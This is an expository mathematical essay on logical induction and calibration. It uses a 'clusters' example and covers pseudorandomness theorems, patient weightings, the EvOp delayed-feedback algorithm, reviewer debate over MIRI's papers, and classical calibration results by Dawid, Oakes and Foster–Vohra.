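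Weights that depend only on the stated probability would not be enough. On clusters, a forecaster who never changes the probability would get the same weight every day, so the test would reduce to the unweighted one. *Logical Induction* includes a theorem with weights of this kind, called recurring calibration. If the sentences given probabilities between a and b have infinite total weight, the frequency of truth among them has a limit point between a and b. The 90% forecaster meets this condition on clusters, since 0.9 is a limit point of the frequency. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* also uses weights of this kind, but its predictor sees each outcome before the next forecast, so the clusters problem does not arise.

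### Sequences that look random to a market

The 90% forecaster fails because a selection of one sentence per block looks like a series of coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues make this resemblance precise by calling a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom with frequency p* over a set of divergent weightings if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p under every weighting in the set. No weighting in the set can then pick out a subsequence whose sentences are true more often, or less often, than the rest. If the truth values came from independent tosses of a coin with probability p of heads, the sequence would, with probability 1, meet this definition for all generable weightings.

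Their Theorem 4.4.2 applies to any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient algorithm can list. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over all generable divergent weightings, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

This theorem is the source of the 10% for "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7".

The hypothesis requires more than that polynomial-time methods fail to predict the digits, because a generable weighting can use the market's prices, and the algorithm that computes those prices may run for much longer than polynomial time. If the prices contained some information about the digits, a weighting could exploit it. The sequence therefore has to look random relative to a particular market, and another logical inductor's prices might contain more information about the digits.

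When Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied forecasting with long delays, they knew of no satisfactory definition of randomness relative to experts with limited resources. They suggested an analogue of Martin-Löf's definition, in which a sequence must have every property that holds with probability 1 for random sequences and that one of the experts can check. Pseudorandomness over generable weightings is less demanding because it tests only frequencies.

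Theorem 4.4.2 does not cover clusters. The weighting that gives every sentence weight 1 is generable, and under it the frequency of truth has no limit. The definition has to exclude weightings that put a lot of weight on a single block in order to include clusters.

### Patient weightings

A *deferral function* f sets a waiting time. For every n, f(n) is greater than n, and an algorithm can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Because the time limit depends on the output, f may grow extremely fast. An efficient trader can still check on day m whether the wait that began on day n is over, by running the computation of f(n) for as many steps as any answer up to m could need. If the computation hasn't finished by then, f(n) is larger than m.

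A divergent weighting is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

wₙ + wₙ₊₁ + … + w_f(n) ≤ C.

The weighting may go on selecting sentences forever, but it can place only a bounded amount of weight within any one waiting period. Three weightings on clusters show the effect of f(n) = 10n:

| Weighting | Total weight from day n to day 10n | Patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every day | 9n + 1 | no |
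| 1/n on day n | at most 2.93 | yes |
| 1 on the first day of each block | at most 2 | yes |

The idea comes from work on delayed forecasts by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, who compare forecasters only on "independent" subsequences, in which each prediction comes after feedback on the one before. This prevents a gambler from betting thousands of times on the same hidden coin. They prove that an algorithm that scores forecasters this way converges to the best possible predictions wherever one of its forecasters makes them. Patience is looser because it allows several selections within one waiting period, as long as their total weight stays bounded.

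Theorem 4.4.5 in *Logical Induction* uses patient weightings and also lets the target probability vary. Let p₁, p₂, … be a generable sequence of rational probabilities. Suppose that for some deferral function f, the weighted average of pᵢ minus the truth value of φᵢ converges to zero under every f-patient generable divergent weighting. The sequence is then *p-varied pseudorandom*, and

Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ → 0.

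For example, suppose the sentences in odd-numbered blocks stated that a remote digit is a 7, and the sentences in even-numbered blocks stated that it is even. The target would be 0.1 in the odd-numbered blocks and 0.5 in the even-numbered blocks. The theorem also has one-sided versions. If the truth values average at least pₙ in the long run under every patient weighting, the price eventually cannot stay below pₙ by any fixed margin. Garrabrant and colleagues use these versions to derive Theorem 4.4.2 for irrational frequencies, which they approximate from both sides with rational numbers.

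### Checking the condition on clusters

In the model where each block has its own fair coin, hidden until the block is over, one can check the hypothesis of Theorem 4.4.5 on clusters with f(n) = 10n. A block that starts on day a ends on day 10a − 9, so it fits inside one waiting period. A patient weighting therefore gives the block total weight vₖ of at most C. This weight can depend on earlier coins but not on the block's own coin.

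Let Vₖ be the total weight through block k. The block's share of the weight is vₖ/Vₖ, and the squares of these shares satisfy

vₖ²/Vₖ² ≤ C × vₖ/Vₖ² ≤ C × (1/Vₖ₋₁ − 1/Vₖ).

When we add up the right-hand sides, all terms but the first and last cancel, so the squared shares have a finite sum. The convergence argument for slowly growing blocks then works here too, but we need the version of Kolmogorov's theorem for martingales (fair games in which the stakes may depend on past results), because the weights may depend on earlier coins. The weighted frequency at the ends of blocks therefore converges to 1/2 with probability 1. Its change within a block tends to 0, since each block adds at most C to a total that grows without limit.

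Each generable weighting is defined by a program, so there are only countably many. With probability 1, the frequency therefore converges to 1/2 under all the patient weightings at once. If the true parities behave the same way relative to the market, Theorem 4.4.5 applies, and a logical inductor's probability for the nth clusters sentence on day n tends to 0.5.

The choice of 10n is not essential. If the blocks grew like 10 to the power 10ᵏ, the newest block would again dominate under the weights 1/n, but a faster-growing f would exclude those weights. The theorem requires only that some deferral function works, and the logical inductor does not need it as an input.

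### Deriving the theorem from recurring unbiasedness

Garrabrant and colleagues prove Theorem 4.4.5 by constructing a trader. The derivation below instead uses recurring unbiasedness, so it shows that the limit-point condition implies the stronger conclusion when the condition holds for every generable weighting.

Suppose the sequence is p-varied pseudorandom for some f, but for some rational ε > 0 the price is more than 2ε below pₙ on infinitely many days. We may assume that f never decreases, because we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(1), …, f(n). The result is still a deferral function, and every weighting patient for the new function is also patient for the old one.

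Now put weight on the days when the price is too low, but do it patiently:

αₙ = (1 − Cₙ) × Lₙ.

Here Lₙ is 0 when the price is at least pₙ − ε, is 1 when the price is at most pₙ − 2ε, and changes linearly in between. Cₙ is the total weight placed on earlier days i whose waiting period is still running, meaning f(i) is at least n.

This weighting has the three properties the argument needs.

- It is generable. Lₙ varies continuously with the prices, and an efficient procedure can check on day n which waiting periods are still running.
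- It is f-patient. On day f(n), the waiting periods of all the days since n are still running, so Cₙ at that point includes all their weight. The formula never lets this running total, plus the weight of the current day, exceed 1.
- It is divergent. If the total weight were finite, the weight still to come after some day would be less than 1/2. Once the earlier waiting periods had ended, Cₙ would stay below 1/2. The next time the price was more than 2ε too low, the formula would add a weight of more than 1/2, which is a contradiction.

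Under this weighting, the bias is the sum of two averages:

average of (price − p) + average of (p − truth value).

The first is at most −ε, because only days with a price below pₙ − ε get any weight. The second converges to zero because the sequence is p-varied pseudorandom. So the bias eventually stays below −ε/2, which means 0 is not a limit point, contradicting recurring unbiasedness. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the price can't be above pₙ + ε infinitely often. Since ε can be as small as we like, the price converges to pₙ.

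On clusters, the construction makes a familiar selection, one sentence per block, without any information about where the blocks begin. Suppose the price is always 0.9, the target is 1/2 and f(n) = 10n. The version for prices that are too high gives weight 1 to day 1 and then selects nothing until day 10 has passed. It next selects days 11, 111 and 1,111, which are the last days of the blocks.

The trader in the original proof follows almost the same rule. When the price is too low, it buys αₙ shares of φₙ, but its count Cₙ also includes every share whose sentence it has not yet confirmed as settled. To confirm this, it searches for a day by which the deductive process had settled the sentence, taking only as many steps as its running time allows. As a result, it never has more than one share at risk. Its plausible losses are bounded, while its gains grow roughly in proportion to ε times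 the number of shares bought.

The derivation from recurring unbiasedness is shorter only because it assumes more: it can omit this budget because the proof of that theorem already gives its own traders one. The direct proof is self-contained and shows how a market with bad prices loses money, and how slowly this can happen. With prices fixed at 0.9, the corresponding trader sells a share from block 4 and then has to wait for digit number Ack(4,4) of π. Computing that digit by known methods takes at least about Ack(4,4) steps, so the trader's next sale would come no earlier than about block 0.3 × 2^(2^65,536).

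### Sequences that these theorems do not cover

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that generable weightings cannot divide every sequence into well-behaved subsequences. Clusters cannot be divided this way if its digits are unpredictable. Suppose an efficient method divided its sentences among m parts, each with a frequency of truth that converges. In every late block, at least one part would receive 1/m or more of the sentences, and the block would then make up at least 0.9/m of that part's total weight. As with the sequence as a whole, the part's frequency could converge only if all such blocks from some point on had the same truth value. One could then use the division to predict the truth value of each late block before computing the digit.

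Patient weightings solve the problem for clusters because they only sample the sequence. But there must be something stable to sample. If no deferral function f and generable sequence of probabilities p meet the hypothesis of Theorem 4.4.5, the theorem gives no target for the price. Recurring unbiasedness still holds, but it may rule out very little.

The limit-point condition can rule out very little when the sequence of truth values is topologically typical. If all the market's prices are fixed, each generable weighting becomes a fixed list of numbers. The argument with long runs of 0s and 1s works for any divergent list, and only countably many such lists are generable. So whatever the prices are, the bias on a typical sequence has 0 as a limit point under all of these weightings at once. A constant price of 0.9 passes every test on such a sequence, including the test on the first sentence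 of each block.

This does not show how often such cases arise among real mathematical statements. If an algorithm can list a sequence of decidable sentences, their truth values form a computable sequence. Only countably many sequences are computable, so a typical set of sequences can exclude them all.

A logical inductor's prices are constrained even where no weighting gives a stable frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm lists a fixed number of sentences for each day, exactly one of which is true, then the sum of their prices on that day approaches 1 as the days go on. A market therefore cannot keep pricing both a sentence and its negation at 0.9, though this theorem alone would still allow 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other.

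## How feedback turns recurring accuracy into convergence

A forecaster who learns the result of each prediction before making the next one can notice a bias and correct it. This is impossible on clusters, because the forecaster has to assign a probability to every sentence in a block before anyone has computed the digit that settles them all. Shortly before the theory of logical induction appeared, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor found that the usual ways of scoring forecasters fail when delays are long, but that a much sparser comparison still works. The feedback theorem for logical inductors uses the same kind of comparison to show that the bias converges to zero.

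### How a gambler gets ahead

The environment is the version of clusters in which each block has its own fair coin flip, hidden until the block is over. A forecaster who gives heads probability p loses (1 − p)² on each day of a block if the coin landed heads and p² if it landed tails. The steady 50% forecaster loses 0.25 a day either way. The gambler, who is always certain of heads, loses nothing on heads and 1 a day on tails.

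With heads for "true", the six-block example gives these total losses:

| After block | Coin | Steady 50%, every day | Gambler, every day | Steady 50%, one day per block | Gambler, one day per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | 2.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | 27.75 | 101 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | heads | 277.75 | 101 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5 | heads | 2,777.75 | 101 | 1.25 | 2 |
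| 6 | tails | 27,777.75 | 100,101 | 1.50 | 3 |

When every day counts, the gambler is ahead after blocks 2, 4 and 5. Let B be the number of days up to the end of a block, which is also the largest possible total loss. If the newest coin landed heads, the gambler can have lost only on earlier blocks, which make up less than a tenth of the days. The gambler's total loss is then below 0.1B, while the steady forecaster's is 0.25B, so the gambler leads by at least 0.15B. If the newest coin landed tails, the gambler has lost more than 0.9B and trails by at least 0.65B. So the gambler is ahead at the end of a block with probability 1/2, whatever happened in earlier blocks.

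The gambler does slightly worse within blocks. After a block of tails, the gambler needs about the first 30% of a block of heads to catch up, and then loses the lead within the first 2% to 4% of a block of tails. On average, the gambler leads on about 43% of the days in a late block.

### Why regret per day cannot go to zero

Research on online learning, where an algorithm predicts outcomes one after another, usually measures performance by *regret*, the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in some comparison set. The usual goal is for regret per day to go to zero.

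Suppose the comparison set contains the gambler who always says heads and another who always says tails. At the end of each block, one of them has called the newest coin correctly. That gambler has lost nothing on the newest block and an average of 0.5 per day on the earlier ones, so the expected loss over all days is below 0.05 per day. No forecaster can have an expected loss below 0.25 per day, because each coin is fair and stays hidden until its block is over. Every forecaster's expected regret is therefore more than 0.2 per day at the end of every block.

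Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor reach the same conclusion by looking at single histories. If a forecaster's average probability for heads in a block is at most 0.5 and the coin lands heads, they put the regret at 15% or more of the largest possible loss. This is right for the steady 50% forecaster, but the guaranteed figure for an arbitrary forecaster is only 12.5%, because the forecaster might have guessed every earlier coin correctly while the gambler got them all wrong. The newest block then adds at least 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to the forecaster's average daily loss over the whole record, and the gambler's earlier losses offset up to 0.1 of that. The smaller figure is still enough for their argument, which shows that with probability 1, every forecaster is on the wrong side of 0.5, or exactly at it, infinitely often.

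In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer disputed the example, arguing that the 50% forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had asked experts to assess some of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) work while considering a grant to the institute. The reviewer's claim is true if you first average each forecaster's loss over all possible coin sequences and then pick the best forecaster. Both gamblers have an expected loss of 0.5 per day, so neither beats the 50% forecaster's 0.25. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead pick the best forecaster separately for each coin sequence and then average. Their impossibility result applies to this comparison in hindsight and does not settle whether an algorithm can learn to forecast well.

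### How long a delay has to be

Short delays do little harm. If every answer arrives τ days late, one can run τ + 1 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has seen the answer to its last prediction when its next turn comes. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, generalize a regret bound of this form. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over n days is at most c√n, the copies together have regret of at most

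(τ + 1) × c√(n/(τ + 1)) = c√((τ + 1)n).

For a fixed delay, regret per day still goes to zero. Random delays, even unbounded ones, increase the regret bound by only a factor of log n if they are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had described this line of work as limited to bounded delays. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers pointed out that the theorem also covers unbounded delays, and that regret per day goes to zero as long as the delays grow more slowly than the time elapsed. In the coin environment, the delays grow just too fast for this. Feedback on the first prediction in a block arrives after a delay about nine times as long as the whole record so far. At the end of the block, τ is about 0.9n, so the bound is proportional to n and doesn't guarantee that regret per day goes to zero.

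*Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, by Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, gives a bound for learners who see only the result of the option they chose, but it fails here for a similar reason. The bound grows with the square root of the total delay, which is about 0.4n² in the coin environment, so the square root is again proportional to n. Their method for unbounded delays skips rounds whose answers take too long.

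### Why weighting by past losses fails

The reviewers also asked why one could not use the exponentially weighted average, a standard method in which each forecaster's weight falls exponentially with its total loss. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that the coin environment was designed to make this method fail.

In the table, the steady forecaster has lost 2,777.75 after block 5, the heads gambler 101 and the tails gambler 11,010. If each unit of loss reduces a forecaster's weight by about 1%, the heads gambler now has about 4 × 10¹¹ times the weight of the steady forecaster. The method then predicts heads with near certainty for all 100,000 days of block 6, where the coin lands tails. The gambler who predicted the last coin correctly always has the lowest total loss, so the method ends up predicting that each coin will repeat the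 last one. Its expected loss is close to 0.5 per day, twice the best possible.

A decaying learning rate can repair this by making later losses count less, but like the weights 1/n on clusters, it stops working once the blocks grow fast enough for the newest one to dominate again. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor reject choosing a new rate for each environment as an ad hoc fix, hardly different from building the right forecaster into the algorithm from the start.

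### EvOp: one test at a time

Their own algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), doesn't count predictions that a forecaster made while waiting for an answer. It takes a numbered list of forecasters, which may be infinite, and works as follows:

1. For two forecasters i and j and a whole number m, find the first day on which both make a prediction and the predictions differ by more than 1/m.
2. Wait until the environment reveals the outcome for that day, ignoring every disagreement in the meantime. Count the day as one test, then look for the next disagreement.
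3. Add up i's loss minus j's loss over all the tests so far, and subtract a small allowance for each test. For squared error the allowance is ε/m², where ε is a fixed number below 1.
4. Adjust this score by adding i and subtracting j and m. Forecaster i's overall score is the highest, and so the worst, that it gets for any j and m.
5. Among the forecasters that make a prediction today, copy the one with the lowest overall score.

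The days that pass step 2 form an *independent* subsequence, the kind of selection that inspired patient weightings. In the coin environment, this selection leaves one test per block. As a result, the gambler trails after every block, and the expected gap grows by 0.25 with each test, as the last two columns of the table show.

The adjustment in step 4 keeps the search finite. A forecaster far down the list starts with a high score, and a distant rival or a tiny disagreement matters only once it produces a large difference in losses.

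The main theorem concerns *Bayes-optimal* forecasters. Each prediction of such a forecaster minimizes the expected loss given the observations so far, and the environment eventually reveals, with probability 1, every outcome the forecaster predicts. If the list contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal on some subsequence, the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss goes to zero along the subsequence. This is stronger than a result about averages because it covers the loss on each day.

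The proof compares the optimal forecaster with each rival. Suppose their forecasts differ by d on a test. Because the answers to all earlier tests are known, the rival's expected squared error is higher by exactly d², while the difference between their squared errors can vary by chance only in proportion to d. An inequality used for fair games then shows that a rival's chance of ever getting ahead by a margin M shrinks exponentially with M. The sum of these chances over all rivals and all values of m is finite because of the adjustment in step 4. The optimal forecaster's overall score therefore stays bounded with probability 1.

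A forecaster that keeps differing from the optimal one by more than 1/m loses at least 1/m² more per test on average. The allowance of ε/m² is too small to offset this, so the forecaster's overall score goes to infinity. Only finitely many forecasters on the list can keep a score below any fixed bound. Each of them either stops making predictions on the subsequence or makes predictions that approach the optimal ones, so EvOp can copy any of them.

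One anonymous reviewer found gaps in the original argument, including a step that treated the random number of tests as fixed, but suspected the argument could be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof had been lax and said that Taylor had written clarifications, which they added to the paper.

### What EvOp needs, and how long it takes

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the list contains an exactly optimal forecaster. If the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal, the theorem does not guarantee that EvOp will match it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that the assumption would hold in any practical setting. Soares agreed that it was strong, but answered that the aim was to predict whatever is predictable among all computations, and that strong assumptions help make this possible.

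The time bounds are extremely weak. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor derive them for a finite list of forecasters that make a prediction every day and keep disagreeing. Let g(n) be a day by which the answer for day n has arrived, and h(n) a day by which forecasters that differ on day n or earlier have differed again. Reducing the probability of failure to p takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/p), where each round applies g and then h to the day number. In the coin environment, each round multiplies the day number by about ten.

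On a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 60% has an expected loss only 0.01 higher per test than one who says 50%, and the difference varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected gap reaches two standard errors after 400 tests. With one test per block, this takes more than 10³⁹⁹ days. If some computations never finish, no function g exists and there is no bound.

EvOp also ignores logical relationships. Its design doesn't ensure that the probabilities of "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" add up to 1. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) presented EvOp alongside an algorithm that respects such relationships but doesn't learn frequencies, and posed the problem of doing both with one algorithm. According to Soares, attempts to combine the two led to logical induction.

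### The feedback theorem for logical inductors

Theorem 4.3.8 in *Logical Induction*, called Unbiasedness From Feedback, carries the idea of independent tests over to a market. It uses a strictly increasing deferral function f to list the test days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. A generable divergent weighting *allows good feedback* if it meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to sentences on test days.
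- An algorithm can compute the truth value of the sentence from day f(n) in time proportional to f(n+1), the number of the next test day.

For any sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient algorithm can list, the bias under such a weighting converges to 0.

The sentences don't have to look random, and the frequency of truth on the test days doesn't have to converge. If that frequency oscillates, the average price has to follow it, which is a much stronger guarantee than recurring unbiasedness.

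The condition on time makes useful test days very rare. If the next test day is never later than some fixed power of the current one, such as its cube, an efficient trader can compute the answer on the test day itself, because traders may use polynomial time. The market's prices on test days must then approach the truth values, so the bias vanishes even without this theorem. The theorem therefore adds something only if the waits keep outgrowing every fixed power of the current test day.

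For the sentences "digit number 2ⁿ of π is even", known methods need at least about 2ⁿ steps to find the digit, so after a test on day n, the next test can't come until about day 2ⁿ. If the first test is on day 2, the next four are on days 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

### A trader that reinvests its winnings

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing a trader that would exploit the market if the bias did not converge to 0. Suppose the bias has a lower limit below zero, so prices on test days are repeatedly too low on average. Then for some ε below 1/6, the bias is below −3ε infinitely often.

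The trader keeps an account that starts at 1 dollar. Let Mᵢ be the amount in it on the ith test day and wᵢ the weight of that day's sentence. The trader buys ε × wᵢ × Mᵢ shares of the sentence, holds them until the next test day and sells them at the price they have then. The account becomes

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ × (1 + ε × wᵢ × (selling price − buying price)).

This trader is legitimate because each order is a continuous function of the prices so far. It can never lose more than its starting dollar, since each bet risks at most a fraction ε of the account.

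On the next test day, an efficient procedure can compute whether the sentence is true. If the market kept pricing such sentences far from their truth values then, other traders could run the same computation and profit without risk. So from some test on, the selling price is within ε of 1 if the sentence is true and within ε of 0 if it is false.

Because the account grows by multiplication, it is easier to follow its logarithm. For x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². Adding this up over the first i tests gives

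ln Mᵢ₊₁ ≥ ε × Wᵢ × (−biasᵢ − 2ε) − C,

where Wᵢ is the total weight of these tests and C is a constant that covers the early tests, when selling prices may still be far from the truth. The term 2ε allows for the x² terms and for small errors in the later selling prices. Whenever the bias is below −3ε, the right-hand side is more than ε² × Wᵢ − C. This happens infinitely often, and Wᵢ grows without limit, so there is no limit on how much the account can hold. The trader exploits the market, which is impossible for a logical inductor. If prices are too high instead, a trader that sells shares gives the same contradiction.

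Suppose the price on every test day is 0.4 and half the sentences turn out true. The bias is then −0.1, and ε can be 0.03. With weight 1 on each test, a true sentence multiplies the account by 1.018 and a false one by 0.988. With equal numbers of each, the account grows by about 0.29% per test and doubles in about 240 tests.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the rule to Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets made up of such bettors and compares the market price with the belief of the best bettor. In the example, a Kelly bettor who knew that half the sentences were true would stake a sixth of the account each time and double it in about 34 tests. The trader in the proof stakes only 1.2%, so its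 account grows more slowly, but this strategy requires knowing only that prices are too low, not the true frequency.

### Why the trader has to see the answers

Reinvestment lets the trader profit from an oscillating bias. A trader without reinvestment buys wᵢ shares on every test day, regardless of what happened before. Its profit after i tests, with every share valued at its true worth, is −biasᵢ × Wᵢ. The trader has gained a tenth of the total weight when the bias falls to −0.1, but has lost four tenths when the bias rises to 0.4. These losses grow with every swing, so the trader does not exploit the market.

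The trader that reinvests makes smaller bets after losing, so it can lose at most a dollar, but a late dip in the bias still makes it rich. To size its bets this way, it has to know how much money it has left, and therefore how its earlier bets turned out. On clusters, it lacks this information most of the time. A trader that staked 1% of its opening account each day on the sentences of block 5 would have staked all its money on one digit after 100 days, with 9,900 sentences still to go.

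The proof of recurring unbiasedness therefore can't rely on reinvestment from one test to the next. It uses an infinite series of traders, each with a budget of one dollar. Suppose the bias stays below −2ε from some day on. Trader k starts on day k and buys wₙ × ε/(1 + k) shares of the sentence for each day n. Once it has bought one share in total, which can't have cost more than a dollar, it stops buying for good and keeps its shares.

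Trader k makes a profit of at least ε. On the day it stops, the average price over the whole record is too low by more than 2ε. The trader missed the days before k, but its daily purchases are so small that trading at the same rate on those days, together with the rounding of its last purchase, could have changed its profit by at most ε.

A single trader of this kind makes only a small, fixed profit, so a larger trader has to profit from copying many of them. The Alignment Forum post *e-ROI Lemma* describes the larger trader as a trading firm with one dollar of capital. The firm copies one small trader until nearly all of that trader's purchases are complete and their profit is certain in every world that is still plausible. It then copies a trader that is just starting. Each round adds a little to the firm's wealth, and the number of rounds is unlimited. The firm may take an enormously long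 time to discover that a profit has become certain, because it has to check by simulating the market and the deductive process from the beginning.

This method rules out a bias that stays above or below zero by a fixed margin, but not one that swings back and forth. Each small trader stops when its budget runs out, and it can't choose to stop on a day when the bias is favorable. If the bias is below −2ε on every late day, the trader stops on a favorable day anyway. If the bias only dips that low from time to time, the trader may stop just after a long run of overpriced sentences and take a loss.

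### Good feedback on clusters

One can choose test days on clusters that allow good feedback, but there are hardly any. A test in block k needs digit number Ack(k,k) of π, and the next test has to wait until a computer could have found it:

| Test | Block | Position of the digit | Wait before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | negligible |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | negligible |
| 3 | 3 | 61 | negligible |
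| 4 | 4 | 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3 | at least about that many days |
| 5 | about 0.3 × 2^(2^65,536) | Ack of that block number, twice | far longer still |

Writing down the number of digits in Ack(4,4) would itself take about 6 × 10^19,727 digits. Anyone who ran this test would get the answers false, true and false, then make a fourth prediction and never find out whether it was right. Three answers are too few to separate a forecaster who always says 50% from one who always says 60%, since the first gives those answers a probability of 12.5% and the second 9.6%.

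Mathematically, the list of test days goes on forever and the theorem applies to it. Defining each new test day by counting the steps of the digit computation makes f a valid deferral function. A logical inductor's bias on these days then converges to 0 even if the digits do not behave like coin flips. If 70% of the tested digits were even in the long run, the average price on test days would approach 70%. Patient weightings can include a sentence from every block and so use far more of the sequence, but the theorem about them applies only if the frequency of truth matches a known target.

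Choosing digits that are easier to compute would not help much. Suppose the sentences in block k were about digit number 2^(10ᵏ) instead. A test on day 1 would require digit 1,024, so the next test could take place around day 1,000, in block 4. That test would require digit number 2^10,000, so the third could not take place until about day 10^3,010. If the digits came early enough to allow frequent feedback, efficient traders could compute them in time to set the prices, and the sentences would no longer be hard to predict.

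## Calibration when each outcome is seen before the next forecast

On clusters, a forecaster has to state thousands of probabilities before learning whether the first was right. A weather forecaster has an easier task because they see each day's weather before making the next forecast. The older theory of calibration, which statisticians developed from the early 1980s on, assumes this immediate feedback. It requires the average error to converge to zero, not just return there infinitely often, and studies which forecasters can achieve this on which sequences.

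### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all infinite sequences of rainy and dry days. Each day, the forecaster states the conditional probability of rain given the weather so far. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that the prior gives probability 1 to the sequences on which the average error converges to zero, so the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated.

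This is because, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. Their average over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days. By the strong law of large numbers for fair games, the average converges to zero with probability 1. The same argument works for any selection of infinitely many days, as long as the forecaster or a critic decides whether to include each day before seeing its weather. There are only countably many computable selection rules, so the forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing all of them at once.

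This argument requires feedback: the forecaster must see each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a Bayesian who knows all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated. A Bayesian without that knowledge expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events (one whose order doesn't affect the probabilities) only if they regard the events as independent. The sentences in a block of clusters are exchangeable but perfectly correlated, so without feedback even a Bayesian with the right prior expects to be poorly calibrated within each block.

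### Two calibrated forecasters must come to agree

A forecaster is *computably calibrated* on a sequence if its average error converges to zero on every infinite set of days that a computable rule can select using the past outcomes and the current forecast. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two computable forecasters are computably calibrated on the same sequence, the difference between their forecasts converges to zero.

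To see why, suppose the first forecaster's probability exceeds the second's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. A rule can calculate both forecasts to within 0.01 and select the days when the calculated difference is at least 0.08. It then selects every day when the true difference is at least 0.1, and the true difference is at least 0.06 on every day it selects. Both forecasters' average errors converge to zero on the selected days, so the average difference between their forecasts must also converge to zero. This contradicts the fact that the difference is always at least 0.06 on those days.

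Dawid concluded that the agreed values can serve as objective probabilities for a single sequence of events, without appeal to repeated trials. These values depend on the information forecasters use. On clusters, a forecaster who sees the earlier outcomes should be certain after the first sentence of each block, while one who doesn't should keep saying 50%.

The restriction to computable forecasters is essential. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives the example of a god who decides by coin tosses, before time begins, which days it will rain. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, and so is the god, who says 0% or 100% and is always right. They never agree, but with probability 1 the god's forecasts are not computable.

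Agreement may also take arbitrarily long, since two computably calibrated forecasters can differ greatly on any finite set of data. Roth and colleagues therefore prove a version for finite samples. Suppose two models disagree substantially about many people. Then one model gives higher probabilities than the other for a large group of these people, so the two predict different average outcomes for that group. Measuring the actual average shows that at least one model is wrong, and correcting it reduces its squared error. The error cannot keep falling, so repeating the procedure soon produces two models that agree about almost everyone.

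Dawid's argument fails if each forecaster's average error merely has 0 as a limit point, because the two averages may get close to zero on different days. With equal weights on clusters, the forecasters who always say 50% and 90% both meet this weaker condition, yet their forecasts stay 40 points apart.

### A sequence on which a given forecaster fails

Is any forecaster calibrated on every sequence? Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that the answer is no for forecasters who don't randomize, and Dawid published a simpler proof alongside. Fix a method that computes each forecast from the past weather, and let the weather follow one rule:

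- if the forecast is below 50%, it rains;
- if the forecast is 50% or more, it stays dry.

If it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, forecasts of 70%, 40%, 55% and 20% are followed by a dry day, a rainy day, a dry day and a rainy day. Every error (stated probability minus outcome) is below −0.5 on days with forecasts below 50%, and at least 0.5 on the other days. At least one group is infinite, and its average error is always at least 0.5 away from zero.

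Requiring only a limit point instead of convergence would not make the forecaster calibrated, because the average error within that group never comes near zero. A Bayesian forecaster can fail in this way and still be certain of being calibrated, because the prior gives the whole sequence of outcomes probability zero. The forecaster gives each day's actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so the prior gives the first n outcomes together a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a billion after 30 days.

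### Randomized forecasts

The construction works only if the weather can depend on the exact forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treated forecasting as a game against Nature and showed that a forecaster who randomizes can win. Nature may know the forecaster's method and the probability of each forecast, but must fix the day's weather before the forecaster draws one.

Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, describes a simple method that Foster designed later. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each of which stands for a range of ten percentage points. The forecaster can use 45%, for example, if it has rained on 40% to 50% of the days with that forecast, or if that forecast has no record yet. If no forecast meets either condition, there must be two neighboring forecasts where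 it has rained too often on the days of the lower one and too rarely on the days of the higher one, because the share of rainy days can't be too low for the bottom range or too high for the top one.

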